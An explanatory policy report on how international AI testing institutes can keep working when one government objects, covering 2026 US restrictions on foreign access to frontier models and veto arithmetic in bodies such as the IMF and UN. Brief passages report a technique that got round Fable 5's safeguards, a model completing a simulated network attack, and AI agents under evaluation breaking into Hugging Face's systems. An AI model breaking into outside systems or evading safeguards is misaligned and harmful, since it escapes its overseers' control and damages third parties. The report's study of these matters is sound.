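# How shared AI testing and safety infrastructure can keep running when one government objects

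## What is shared AI testing infrastructure, and how can one government stop it?

Shared AI testing infrastructure is the institutions, methods and technical systems that several governments use to check what advanced AI models can do and how dangerous they are. Most of it is new. Britain opened the first state-backed testing institute in November 2023, nine countries and the European Union formed a network of such institutes a year later, and international tracking of AI chips is still a proposal. Governments have reason to pool this work because a handful of companies, most of them American, build the strongest models, and people everywhere use them or are affected by them.

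A shared testing body needs votes, money, premises, staff and models to test, and a government that controls one of these can often stop its work. A government that owns the building or licenses the chips can do this as surely as one that can block a decision by vote, so anyone designing such a body has reason to treat both powers as vetoes.

### Testing bodies, standards and compute monitoring

A testing body employs people to evaluate AI models. The best-known example is Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a directorate of the science and technology ministry. An evaluation is a set of tasks that measures what a model can do in some area, such as mathematics or finding flaws in software. The testers decide what to measure, choose the tasks and settings, run the model, and score its answers by hand, with a program or with a second model as judge.

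Small differences in how a test is run can change the result. In the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), American, British and Singaporean testers gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the same set of school mathematics problems. The Singaporean team measured 89.9% correct answers, the British team 94.8% and the American team 96.4%. The teams exchanged code and logs and found that the scores differed because their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and allowed different lengths of reasoning. After the fix, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. On a reading test that included unanswerable questions, the teams deliberately worded their instructions differently, and the scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7 out of 100.

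In pre-deployment testing, outsiders evaluate a model before its developer releases it, while the developer can still fix faults or hold the model back. UK AISI tested two models from the American company Anthropic, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, before their release. In a House of Lords debate reported in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a questioner told the minister that the institute had found ways round the safeguards before the launch and that Anthropic had gone ahead anyway. UK AISI could not have forced the company to wait. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute cannot even compel developers to hand over models and depends on their goodwill. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers the national institutes of ten countries, including Britain, Japan,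 Korea and France, and finds that none has enforcement powers.

Evaluation standards are agreed methods that let one government check and compare another's results. A recent example is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which links the testing institutes. It says evaluators should define in advance what they are measuring, record every setting, and practise *capability elicitation*, the effort to bring out abilities that a model has but does not display under default settings. A tester who skips elicitation will underestimate the model, while one who adjusts the prompts on the same questions that produce the final score will probably overestimate it. A rule of thumb is therefore to adjust the prompts on 70 to 80% of the questions and keep the other 20 to 30% unseen for the final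 score.

The guidance covers only automated tests that already exist. It leaves out AI agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and the interpretation of results. Governments seem most likely to disagree about interpretation, since two of them can accept the same score but differ on whether it is alarming.

Compute monitoring means tracking where advanced AI chips are and checking what their owners use them for. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an International AI Agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and its nuclear inspectors, along with a Secure Chips Agreement and a chip-tracking regime. It also concedes that governments will not adopt such a system immediately. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests that monitors certify the total computation used to train a model, its type and size, the completion of safety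 tests before release, and any limits the developer has declared on where and how people may use it.

### The Network and its work

The Network is the nearest thing to a working international testing body. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, ten countries and the EU declared that they wanted to build such a network. The members date its establishment to November 2024, when their experts first met, in San Francisco. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) recounts that Germany and Italy signed in Seoul but did not get their own seats, while Kenya got one without having signed. The EU takes part through its AI Office, the only participant with substantial regulatory powers.

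The United States was the first chair, and its institute led the 2024 pilot test with Britain and Singapore. Two larger exercises followed without the United States. In February 2025 the other nine members tested how well models keep to safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* lists the same nine members for a July 2025 test of AI agents, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks.

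The Network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its present name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, where the UK also became Network Coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a new focus on the science of measurement. The new name leaves out "safety", which the British and American institutes had dropped from their own names earlier that year.

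In February 2026 the members issued eight points of agreement and five open questions, set out in the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed, for example, that evaluators should state their objectives beforehand, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, and consider how a model performs in different languages. They could not settle how flexible a common template for test reports should be. In July 2026 they met again in Seoul and completed the guidance on automated evaluation, their first best-practice document. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) adds that the Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes each wrote a paper on one of the open questions, and that agents will get particular attention in the next round of guidance.

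This technical work is useful but modest. Nothing it produces obliges a company to submit a model or a government to accept a result.

### No treaty, no budget, no voting rule

The founding text, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), is not a treaty and has no binding duties or clauses on duration or withdrawal. The signatories express a "shared intent" to take steps towards a common scientific understanding and a "shared ambition" to develop a network. The steps "may include" joint evaluations and sharing information about models.

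The members also did not create a common fund. At the launch they announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, but NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network* lists separate pledges by governments and charities. South Korea promised $1.8 million a year for four years through its own institute, Australia about $1.4 million a year through its science agency, and the Knight Foundation, an American charity, $3 million. The American government pledged $3.8 million through USAID, the foreign-aid agency it closed in 2025.

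*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) found that the Network had no secretariat and that the British and American governments organised its work at their own expense. It proposed a small secretariat with permanent seats for those two countries and rotating seats for others. *Safer together*, a post from the same period that draws on work by the think tank The Future Society, set out other options: rotate the secretariat among members, fix it in one country, or place it inside an organisation such as the UN or the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The members have since settled on a coordinator, which looks like a lighter arrangement. The British government uses the word "coordinator" for the Network, although it uses "secretariat" for its role in the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment (Parallel Parliament,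 *Artificial Intelligence*).

The Network appears to have no published voting rule. The American fact sheet left questions of governance and structure to the San Francisco meeting. At the time, Adan and colleagues found no formal procedure for admitting members or making decisions, and thought the Network was better described as a gathering of entities than as an entity itself. The members' announcements of December 2025, February 2026 and July 2026 contain no such procedure and mention no treaty or common budget. The members may have an unpublished understanding, but nothing public points to one. Other governments have written rules for an AI body. The Council of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an older intergovernmental forum, approved the revised version of GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022).

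The Network has no rules that give any member a veto, and nine members could run two joint tests without asking the tenth. But no member owes the Network anything, and if the coordinator lost interest, the Network would have no staff of its own to continue the work and no money to hire any. Its common documents also seem to require general agreement by custom, since participants in February 2026 listed the points they disagreed on as open questions instead of voting on them. An objector can therefore keep a subject out of the common text without any formal right to do so.

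Members can also steer the shared work towards their own interests. NIST, the American standards agency, issued *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) to accompany the same February list. It credits CAISI, the US testing body, with founding the Network and commits CAISI to continue advocating for US interests there. This is ordinary diplomacy, and the other members have no agreed mandate they could cite to object to it.

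### Six ways to stop shared work

A *mandate* is the written grant of tasks and powers under which a body works, including how long it holds them. A mandate can be quite easy to change. A ministerial decision, not an Act of Parliament, created UK AISI, and its mandate shifted twice within 15 months, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026).

A body with several member governments also needs a rule for making decisions. Under *consensus*, a decision passes if no member formally objects. A government with doubts can stay silent and let it pass, but a single objection blocks it. Under a *qualified majority*, a decision needs a set share of the votes, greater than half, and sometimes must meet a second condition. The EU's Council of ministers, for instance, usually needs the support of 55% of the member states, which must also represent 65% of the EU's population.

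The simplest way for one government to stop shared work is to vote no on a decision that requires unanimity. In December 2023, Hungary alone held up €50 billion of EU aid to Ukraine, and the other 26 governments had to wait until February 2024 for its consent.

A government can also stop a body by blocking appointments or the renewal of its mandate. The United States has blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeal court since 2017, and since December 2019 the court has had too few judges to hear new cases. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions against North Korea, and the panel closed a month later. Founders of a new body can easily overlook this method because they tend to argue about how the body will make daily decisions and pay less attention to when its mandate expires.

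Voting against a decision and refusing to appoint or renew are *formal vetoes*, because the rules give the objector that power. The remaining methods are *practical vetoes*. They come from controlling something the body needs, and they work regardless of the rules.

Withholding money is the most familiar way for one government to disrupt shared infrastructure. In 2011 the United States stopped paying its dues to UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, cutting the agency's budget by more than a fifth.

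A government can also leave, fully or in part. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* describes the United States as having withdrawn from the Network's joint testing, and judges the Network's coordinating role "increasingly nominal" as a result. The lists of participants support the claim of withdrawal, but the judgement about the Network's role goes too far. American officials attended the directors' meeting of July 2025, according to an Australian government notice, and CAISI hosted the meeting in San Diego that December. The other members finished both tests and then the 2026 guidance. The United States withheld its testers' skill and whatever access to models might have come with it, which hurts a testing body more than missing a meeting does.

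A *host state* is the country where a shared body or facility is located, and it controls the border, the premises and the power supply. In 1988 the United States refused Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, a visa to address the UN General Assembly in New York, so the Assembly moved its debate to Geneva. Moving a data centre full of AI chips would take much longer than the few weeks diplomats need to move a debate.

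The last is the *home state*, whose law governs the company that develops the model or makes the chip. Adan and colleagues thought companies had probably opened their models to the American and British institutes because they had a presence in those countries and felt pressure from their governments. The Network had no comparable leverage. British testers had access to the newest models in October 2026, but only after reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from them, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The Network's pilot test avoided this problem because it used Llama 3.1, an open model that testers can download and run on their own machines. To test closed models, which include the most capable ones, they need the company's cooperation, and the company has to consider its government's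 wishes. A state that controls chip exports has similar leverage over any shared facility that needs to buy chips.

An institution's design can protect it from a formal veto but leave it open to a practical one, or the reverse. The United States stopped its payments to UNESCO because the agency's members had voted 107 to 14 to admit Palestine as a full member. Majority voting worked as intended and gave the American government no formal way to block the decision, so it withheld money instead. The North Korea panel had the opposite weakness. A single vote ended it, even though it had expert staff, UN funding and some fifteen years of work behind it.

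For AI testing, practical vetoes are more pressing than formal ones, at least for now. The Network has no formal veto. Even if its members adopted majority voting and nine of them voted to test the next American model before its release, they would still have to ask an American company for the model.

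## What did the 2026 disputes over access to American models show?

Between June and October 2026 the US government showed several times that it could decide, without a vote by any international body, which foreigners used the strongest American models and when. It stopped its own testing body from publishing. It also banned foreign access to two Anthropic models, then lifted the ban after 18 days. Later it reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from UK AISI until American testers had seen them. By British accounts, it dropped that request in October.

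### June: the publication halt and the export order

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that asks companies to submit powerful models for government testing 30 days before general release. Lobbying had reportedly cut the period from 90 days, according to *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), a comment from the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House. The scheme is voluntary. It still puts the American government ahead of every other partner, and a classified threshold determines which models it covers, as *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the defence think tank RUSI, points out.

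A week later the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations while the government put the order into effect. The article, available from Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, adds that CAISI kept testing internally. The White House had also made CAISI take down an announcement about working with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross and said the administration was working closely together, without denying the report.

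The dispute was partly about who in Washington should control testing. Some officials thought the executive order gave a new group the work CAISI already did, and OpenAI argued for preserving the centre's powers. Gil (2026) reports in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* that the officials behind the halt worried that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons.

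The halt seems to have lasted. HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* reports that CAISI had released no regular assessments since August, when Congress began asking about the halt, and had no permanent director. This is thin evidence, because the article looks like a machine rewrite and gets the centre's name wrong. In September the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued federal agencies over the secrecy of their model testing (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). Other members of the Network cannot compare their results with CAISI's if CAISI withholds them, although it may still share some privately.

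Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, the day of the Journal's report. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse and went on general release, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, the company received an order to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

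A US official confirmed the order. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

The legal instrument was an "is informed" letter. Ordinary export rules publicly list which goods need a licence for which destinations. In an "is informed" letter, the Commerce Department privately tells a single company that it needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction, and the requirement applies immediately. According to Just Security, the department had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

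Using such a letter to stop people from typing questions into a chatbot raised different legal questions. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines it. One of the rules the department cited concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, yet the order covered foreigners of every nationality. The department also had to treat access to a model as an export. American law does count the release of technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country. But a user of Fable 5 receives only answers, not the model's code or its weights, the numerical parameters that make it work.

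The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by collecting enough of its answers, a method known as distillation. The essay finds this unconvincing because the same rules do not count giving a foreigner a compiled program as this kind of export, although a patient engineer can reconstruct the source code from it. Lawfare was more favorable to the government, arguing that it had at least a plausible legal framework. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

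The doubts did not slow the shutdown. Anthropic publicly disagreed but complied the same day. UK AISI had tested both models before their release, but that did not get Britain an exemption. Downing Street lobbied for one, but a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance", according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*.

The government eased the controls for Americans first, letting a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change on X, and Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

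Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and that Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. It also says the company promised the government expanded early access to future models, staff to work beside its testers and computing power for their research. DW reported that Lutnick's letter, seen by Reuters, likewise tied the lifting of the controls to commitments by the company. The United States therefore came out of the dispute with better access to Anthropic's models than before, while foreign institutions still did not know when they would get Mythos 5 back.

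OpenAI restricted a model without being ordered to. On 25 June a source told Axios that the White House had asked the company to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first such request before a launch. In July CNBC reported that both companies now needed government approval for the lists of partners who could use their restricted cybersecurity models. A White House official replied that the government does not approve releases and that participation is voluntary, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

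### September and October: Mythos 5.1 and the British testers

On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, again a single model with two levels of safeguards. It released the Mythos version only to a set of US organisations and said in *Made with Fable 5.1* that it was working with the US government to widen access. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* recounts a later Financial Times report that UK AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 before launch, although comparable American organisations had. According to that report, this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before release.

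UK AISI confirmed in a letter to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes the passage. The British testers could presumably still try Fable 5.1 once it was on general sale, but they had lost the chance to find faults before launch. They also could not examine the version with fewer safeguards, which is better for measuring what the model can do in a cyberattack.

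On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross heads. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. An unnamed senior American official told Politico that the request was made "because they're American companies" and that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model.

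That last claim is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's testing of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, at about the time Anthropic was withholding Mythos 5.1. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told IT Pro about the test (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*), and the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told Parliament the same. American testers may have finished with Astra first, or officials may have applied the policy unevenly. Anthropic has not publicly explained its decision. Politico thought the company appeared to be complying with the request, which is likely, but the request became public more than three weeks after Mythos 5.1 came out.

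The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed itself and that American developers could again give Britain early access to their models. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters, according to CNA. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the country had retained access to the most powerful models before release. The only model he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The September reports had not mentioned Google, so his example is weak evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic had resumed early access.

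Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", though he was confident of testing the latest generation of models. Bloomberg's report, carried by NDTV Profit, adds that the Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying, while Narayan credited a recent gathering with King Charles. Britain seems to have regained access through skilful diplomacy, and would have to do so again if Washington withdrew it.

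### The EU's slower route

The European Union negotiated for longer and got less access. Anthropic previewed Mythos in April and, after European lobbying, proposed in late May to give access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The two sides then argued for months over the type and scope of access, and the American export order complicated the talks. On 10 September a European Commission spokesman confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. The agency did not have Mythos 5.1, released nine days earlier, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

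ENISA got access to Mythos 5 three months after its launch, so it could not influence the release, but it could still use the model to look for weaknesses in European systems. ENISA got this access through negotiation, although the EU's AI Office can legally demand access to a model.

### How a home state can veto without voting

UK AISI gets models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers. The American government can block this access by giving a developer a good enough reason not to hand over the model. It does not need to amend or break the agreement, or even be a party to it.

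An export order gives a company the strongest reason to withhold a model, since the company must obey or break the law. Once everyone has seen an order, a request can be enough. RUSI makes this point about the June executive order, arguing that officials can command what a company now offers voluntarily. Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a detailed Greek account of Politico's story, reports that in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from UK AISI, and the companies had to choose between complying and risking its displeasure.

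A company that has to choose between UK AISI and the American government has much more to lose by refusing the Americans. UK AISI cannot penalise a company that stops cooperating. The American government can impose a licence requirement overnight, and it is also an important customer. Earlier in 2026 the US defence department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", the first time it had done this to an American company. Anthropic, or any company that had watched this happen, would have to value British testing very highly to refuse the White House.

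This practical veto also leaves less of a record than a formal one. Russia had to vote publicly in the Security Council to end the UN panel on North Korea. The September request reached the public through anonymous officials, and Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had given UK AISI no explanation for withholding Mythos 5.1, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A testing body may not know at first whether a government has blocked its access or a company has lost interest, so it may not know whom to lobby.

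### The security case and the objections

The argument for some restriction is serious. UK AISI's evaluation in April found that the preview version of Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Every extra organisation that holds such a model with its safeguards reduced is another place from which it could leak. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that the senior official told Politico the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing new models with partners. That aim is reasonable when a model may find flaws in those systems faster than people can repair them.

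This is a reason for American testers to go first, but it does not justify shutting allies out until after launch. If American testers use the full 30 days the executive order provides, allied testers have no time before release unless the company gives them access in parallel or delays the release. An American review with a fixed end date would meet the stated concern and place a much smaller burden on everyone else.

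The June order is harder to defend. Anthropic found that every model it tried, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the single exploit in the Amazon report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but the government lifted the order after less than three weeks. The company accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but objects that this one acted without a transparent process set out in law.

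Some of the American reasons have little to do with leaks. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. On this view, a British-led network that depends on early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. McBride called any British AI strategy that relies on UK AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". If McBride is right, better security at UK AISI would not resolve the American objections.

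Researchers mainly object that the restrictions make testing worse. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, called withholding Mythos 5.1 a worrying precedent and noted that UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. Excluding UK AISI means that fewer and possibly less well-equipped people look for dangerous faults before release. Chatham House adds that denying allied institutes access to the models does not prepare the United States for a cross-border crisis, and weakens the evidence and trust that governments would need in one.

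In Britain the argument soon turned to dependence on American-controlled models. Lawmakers warned in July that the country's AI strategy might rest on continued access to them, as eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* (2026) reports. Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, raised a similar concern with Parliament, and Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* cites the June shutdown as an example of how quickly decisions taken elsewhere can change what Britain can use. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argued instead that governments should make independent testing compulsory, because an institute that relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth". Compulsory testing would at least give companies a legal reason to cooperate, although an American order could then leave them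 with conflicting legal obligations.

RUSI expects the cut-off to strengthen Europe's push for home-grown models and to make other countries more willing to rely on open models, many of them Chinese. When the Chinese company Moonshot released a model in July that matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark, even David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that the rest of the world would not follow American rules.

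### What a different voting rule would have changed

If a majority of the Network had voted to test Mythos 5.1 before release, the Network could only have asked Anthropic, which would have known that its own government wanted to go first. A vote also could not have changed the June order, which the Commerce Department addressed to a company, or the halt at CAISI, whose staff answer to the American government whatever the Network decides.

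A vote might have added some political pressure. Britain got its access back by talking to Washington, and nine governments asking together could have carried more weight than one. But a vote could also have backfired by giving an American administration already inclined to see foreign testing as foreign control a formal decision, taken over its objection, to cite. The United States stopped paying UNESCO after losing a vote there, and withholding models would take less effort. Britain might also have had mixed feelings about a joint demand. The Telegraph described the access Britain obtained in October as preferential, and the reports mention no such arrangement for other members of the Network.

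Majority voting can still help with decisions that members can carry out themselves, such as adopting a test method or publishing a joint result, but it cannot give them access to a model. A system meant to keep running despite an American objection therefore has to deal with access separately, through a legal duty on the developer, a commitment from the developer's home country with serious consequences for breaking it, or tests that do not need the developer's cooperation.

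## Does majority voting remove the veto?

Majority voting removes a government's formal veto only if that government has too few votes to block a decision alone. A body that gives every member one vote easily meets this condition, but one that allocates votes in proportion to financial contributions often doesn't, because the largest contributor may still have enough votes to block a decision.

### The arithmetic of blocking

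Suppose a body has *n* votes and a proposal needs *k* of them to pass. A member or group can block the proposal if it holds at least *n* − *k* + 1 votes, because fewer than *k* votes then remain. The smallest group that can do this is called a *blocking minority*.

An imaginary testing body has ten member governments, as many as the Network, with one vote each. Under unanimity, *k* is 10, and 10 − 10 + 1 = 1, so any member can block a proposal. Under a two-thirds rule, a proposal needs seven votes, because two thirds of ten is 6.67, and four members can block it. Under a simple majority, it needs six votes, and five members can block it. A lone objector loses its veto as soon as the threshold drops from ten votes to nine, and each further one-vote reduction means it needs one more ally to block a proposal.

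The effect of an abstention depends on how the rules count votes. If they count all members, abstaining has the same effect as voting no. Many bodies count only members "present and voting", which leaves abstainers out of *n*. If four of the ten governments abstain under that rule, a two-thirds majority is four of the remaining six votes, so four governments can commit a body of ten unless the rules set a minimum number of votes.

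Suppose ten members divide 100 votes in proportion to what they pay, and a proposal needs 65 votes to pass, so 36 votes can block it. A government that pays 40% of the budget has 40 votes and can block any proposal alone, even if the other nine members cast all 60 of their votes in favor.

| Rule in the ten-member body | Votes to pass | Votes to block | Can one member block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, one vote each | 10 | 1 | Yes, any member |
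| Two thirds, one vote each | 7 | 4 | No |
| Simple majority, one vote each | 6 | 5 | No |
| 65% of 100 weighted votes | 65 | 36 | Yes, the 40% contributor |

A member has a veto whenever the threshold is higher than the combined share of everyone else. The founders of this body could remove the veto by lowering the threshold to 60 votes or by capping every member at 35. They would also have to watch the shares over time, because a government that pays 30% has no veto under a 65% rule but gains one if the others cut their payments until its share reaches 36%.

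Intelsat, a satellite organisation founded in 1964, had a dominant member of this kind, the United States. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough research note that draws partly on conversations with language models, describes Intelsat's first voting rule. Important decisions needed the votes of the United States plus another 12.5%, which meant some European support. After 60 days the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, which the United States could get without any European votes. Intelsat's permanent agreement, in force from 1973, capped each member at 40% of the votes. Decisions normally needed two thirds, so a member at the cap could still block them. But the board could also act if all but three of its governors agreed, regardless of their voting shares, so the United States then needed three allies to block a decision.

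### The IMF's 85% rule

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, is the best-known case of a veto that survives under majority voting. Each member pays in a quota, and its votes depend mostly on the size of that quota. The most important decisions, such as changing the quotas or the Fund's charter, need 85% of the votes. The United States has 16.49%, according to Ethiopian Business Review's *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota*, which leaves 83.51% for all the other members together. The United States is therefore the only country that can block these decisions alone.

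In December 2023 the IMF's governors agreed to raise every quota by half, on condition that members with 85% of the quotas consented in writing. The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025) records that 132 members with 72.78% had consented by late October 2025. They included China, Japan, Germany and Russia, but not the United States. If every member except the United States had consented, the total would have been about 82.6%, short of the required 85%.

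The Fund's executive board can extend the deadline by a simple majority of votes cast, and it has done so repeatedly, most recently in the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026). A majority can therefore keep the proposal open but cannot put it into effect. In October 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he was still working to get the increase through Congress, according to IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'*.

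A government can hold up a decision in this way even when it supports the decision. American law requires Congress to approve any change in the country's IMF quota. The IMF's governors passed an earlier set of reforms in December 2010, but the reforms still lacked American consent when the Congressional Research Service (2015) described Congress's role in them. Congress approved them more than five years after the governors did, according to Devex's *3 things to know about IMF quota reform*. Giving a state a veto over an AI body may also give one to that state's legislature.

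The IMF kept lending through both delays. Its staff judged in 2025 that it had adequate resources, because most of its creditors had extended temporary loans to cover the gap. The American veto applies to the Fund's structure and financing, and much less to its daily work. A testing body could probably keep running under such a veto for some years.

### The vote on the UN's scientific panel on AI

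Each of the UN General Assembly's 193 members has one vote. In February 2026, the Assembly outvoted the United States on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts who assess the technology's opportunities and risks. The Assembly had created the panel in an August 2025 resolution, which also set up an annual meeting of governments called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Denmark, speaking for the EU, welcomed the consensus on that resolution, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

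There was no longer a consensus when the Assembly appointed the experts on 12 February 2026. According to the United Nations' meeting record, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the US delegate asked for a recorded vote and registered a "strong objection" to the panel "as currently constituted", out of concern for American sovereignty. She called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She argued that the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to regulate or stifle technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

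The Assembly appointed all 40 by 117 votes to 2. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained and the other 72 member states did not vote. To block the appointments, the United States would have needed 60 of the 119 votes for or against under a simple majority, and still 40 under the two-thirds rule that the Assembly uses for important questions.

The members voted on the whole list at once, so no government could block individual experts. The drawback was that a government also couldn't use its vote to object to just one. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert nominated by Russia, who it said had close links to Russian state institutions, so it abstained on all 40.

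The experts serve until February 2029 and first met on 3 March. On 1 July they published the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, which covers seven areas from economics to child safety. In it they warn that safeguards are not keeping up with what AI can do. The panel also found that most countries, including rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. That finding strengthens the case for sharing the work of testing.

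In September the panel examined a case in which agents that OpenAI, an American company, was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the panel's brief on the case. The experts concluded that stopping this incident does not assure that people can reliably control more capable agents, and suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. The UN does not review or approve the panel's findings, so there was no approval stage at which the United States could block them.

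American officials still took part in some of what followed the vote. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that a White House adviser spoke at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva in July, where the panel presented its report. But the American position did not soften. Two days after the September brief, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme of control" for AI, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*.

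The panel could operate without American support because it needs little from any government. Its experts review existing research and do not test models, so they don't need companies to provide any, and the co-chairs chose not to make policy recommendations. A testing institute could copy the panel's method of appointment, but it would still need companies to provide their models.

### Chemical weapons and the ozone layer

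In August 2015 the UN Security Council set up a joint investigation with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to find out who was using chemical weapons in Syria. The investigators blamed the Syrian government for several attacks and the Islamic State group for others. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an attempt to extend their mandate in October 2017 and two more that November, and the investigation ended.

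Britain and other governments then called a special session of all the OPCW's members, where Russia had no veto. If the members cannot reach consensus, they decide matters of substance by two thirds of those present and voting. On 27 June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to have the OPCW's own staff identify the perpetrators. With 106 votes cast, the proposal needed 71 to pass, so 36 opponents could have blocked it. The 82 supporters were fewer than half of the organisation's 193 members, so the proposal would have failed under a rule requiring a majority of all members.

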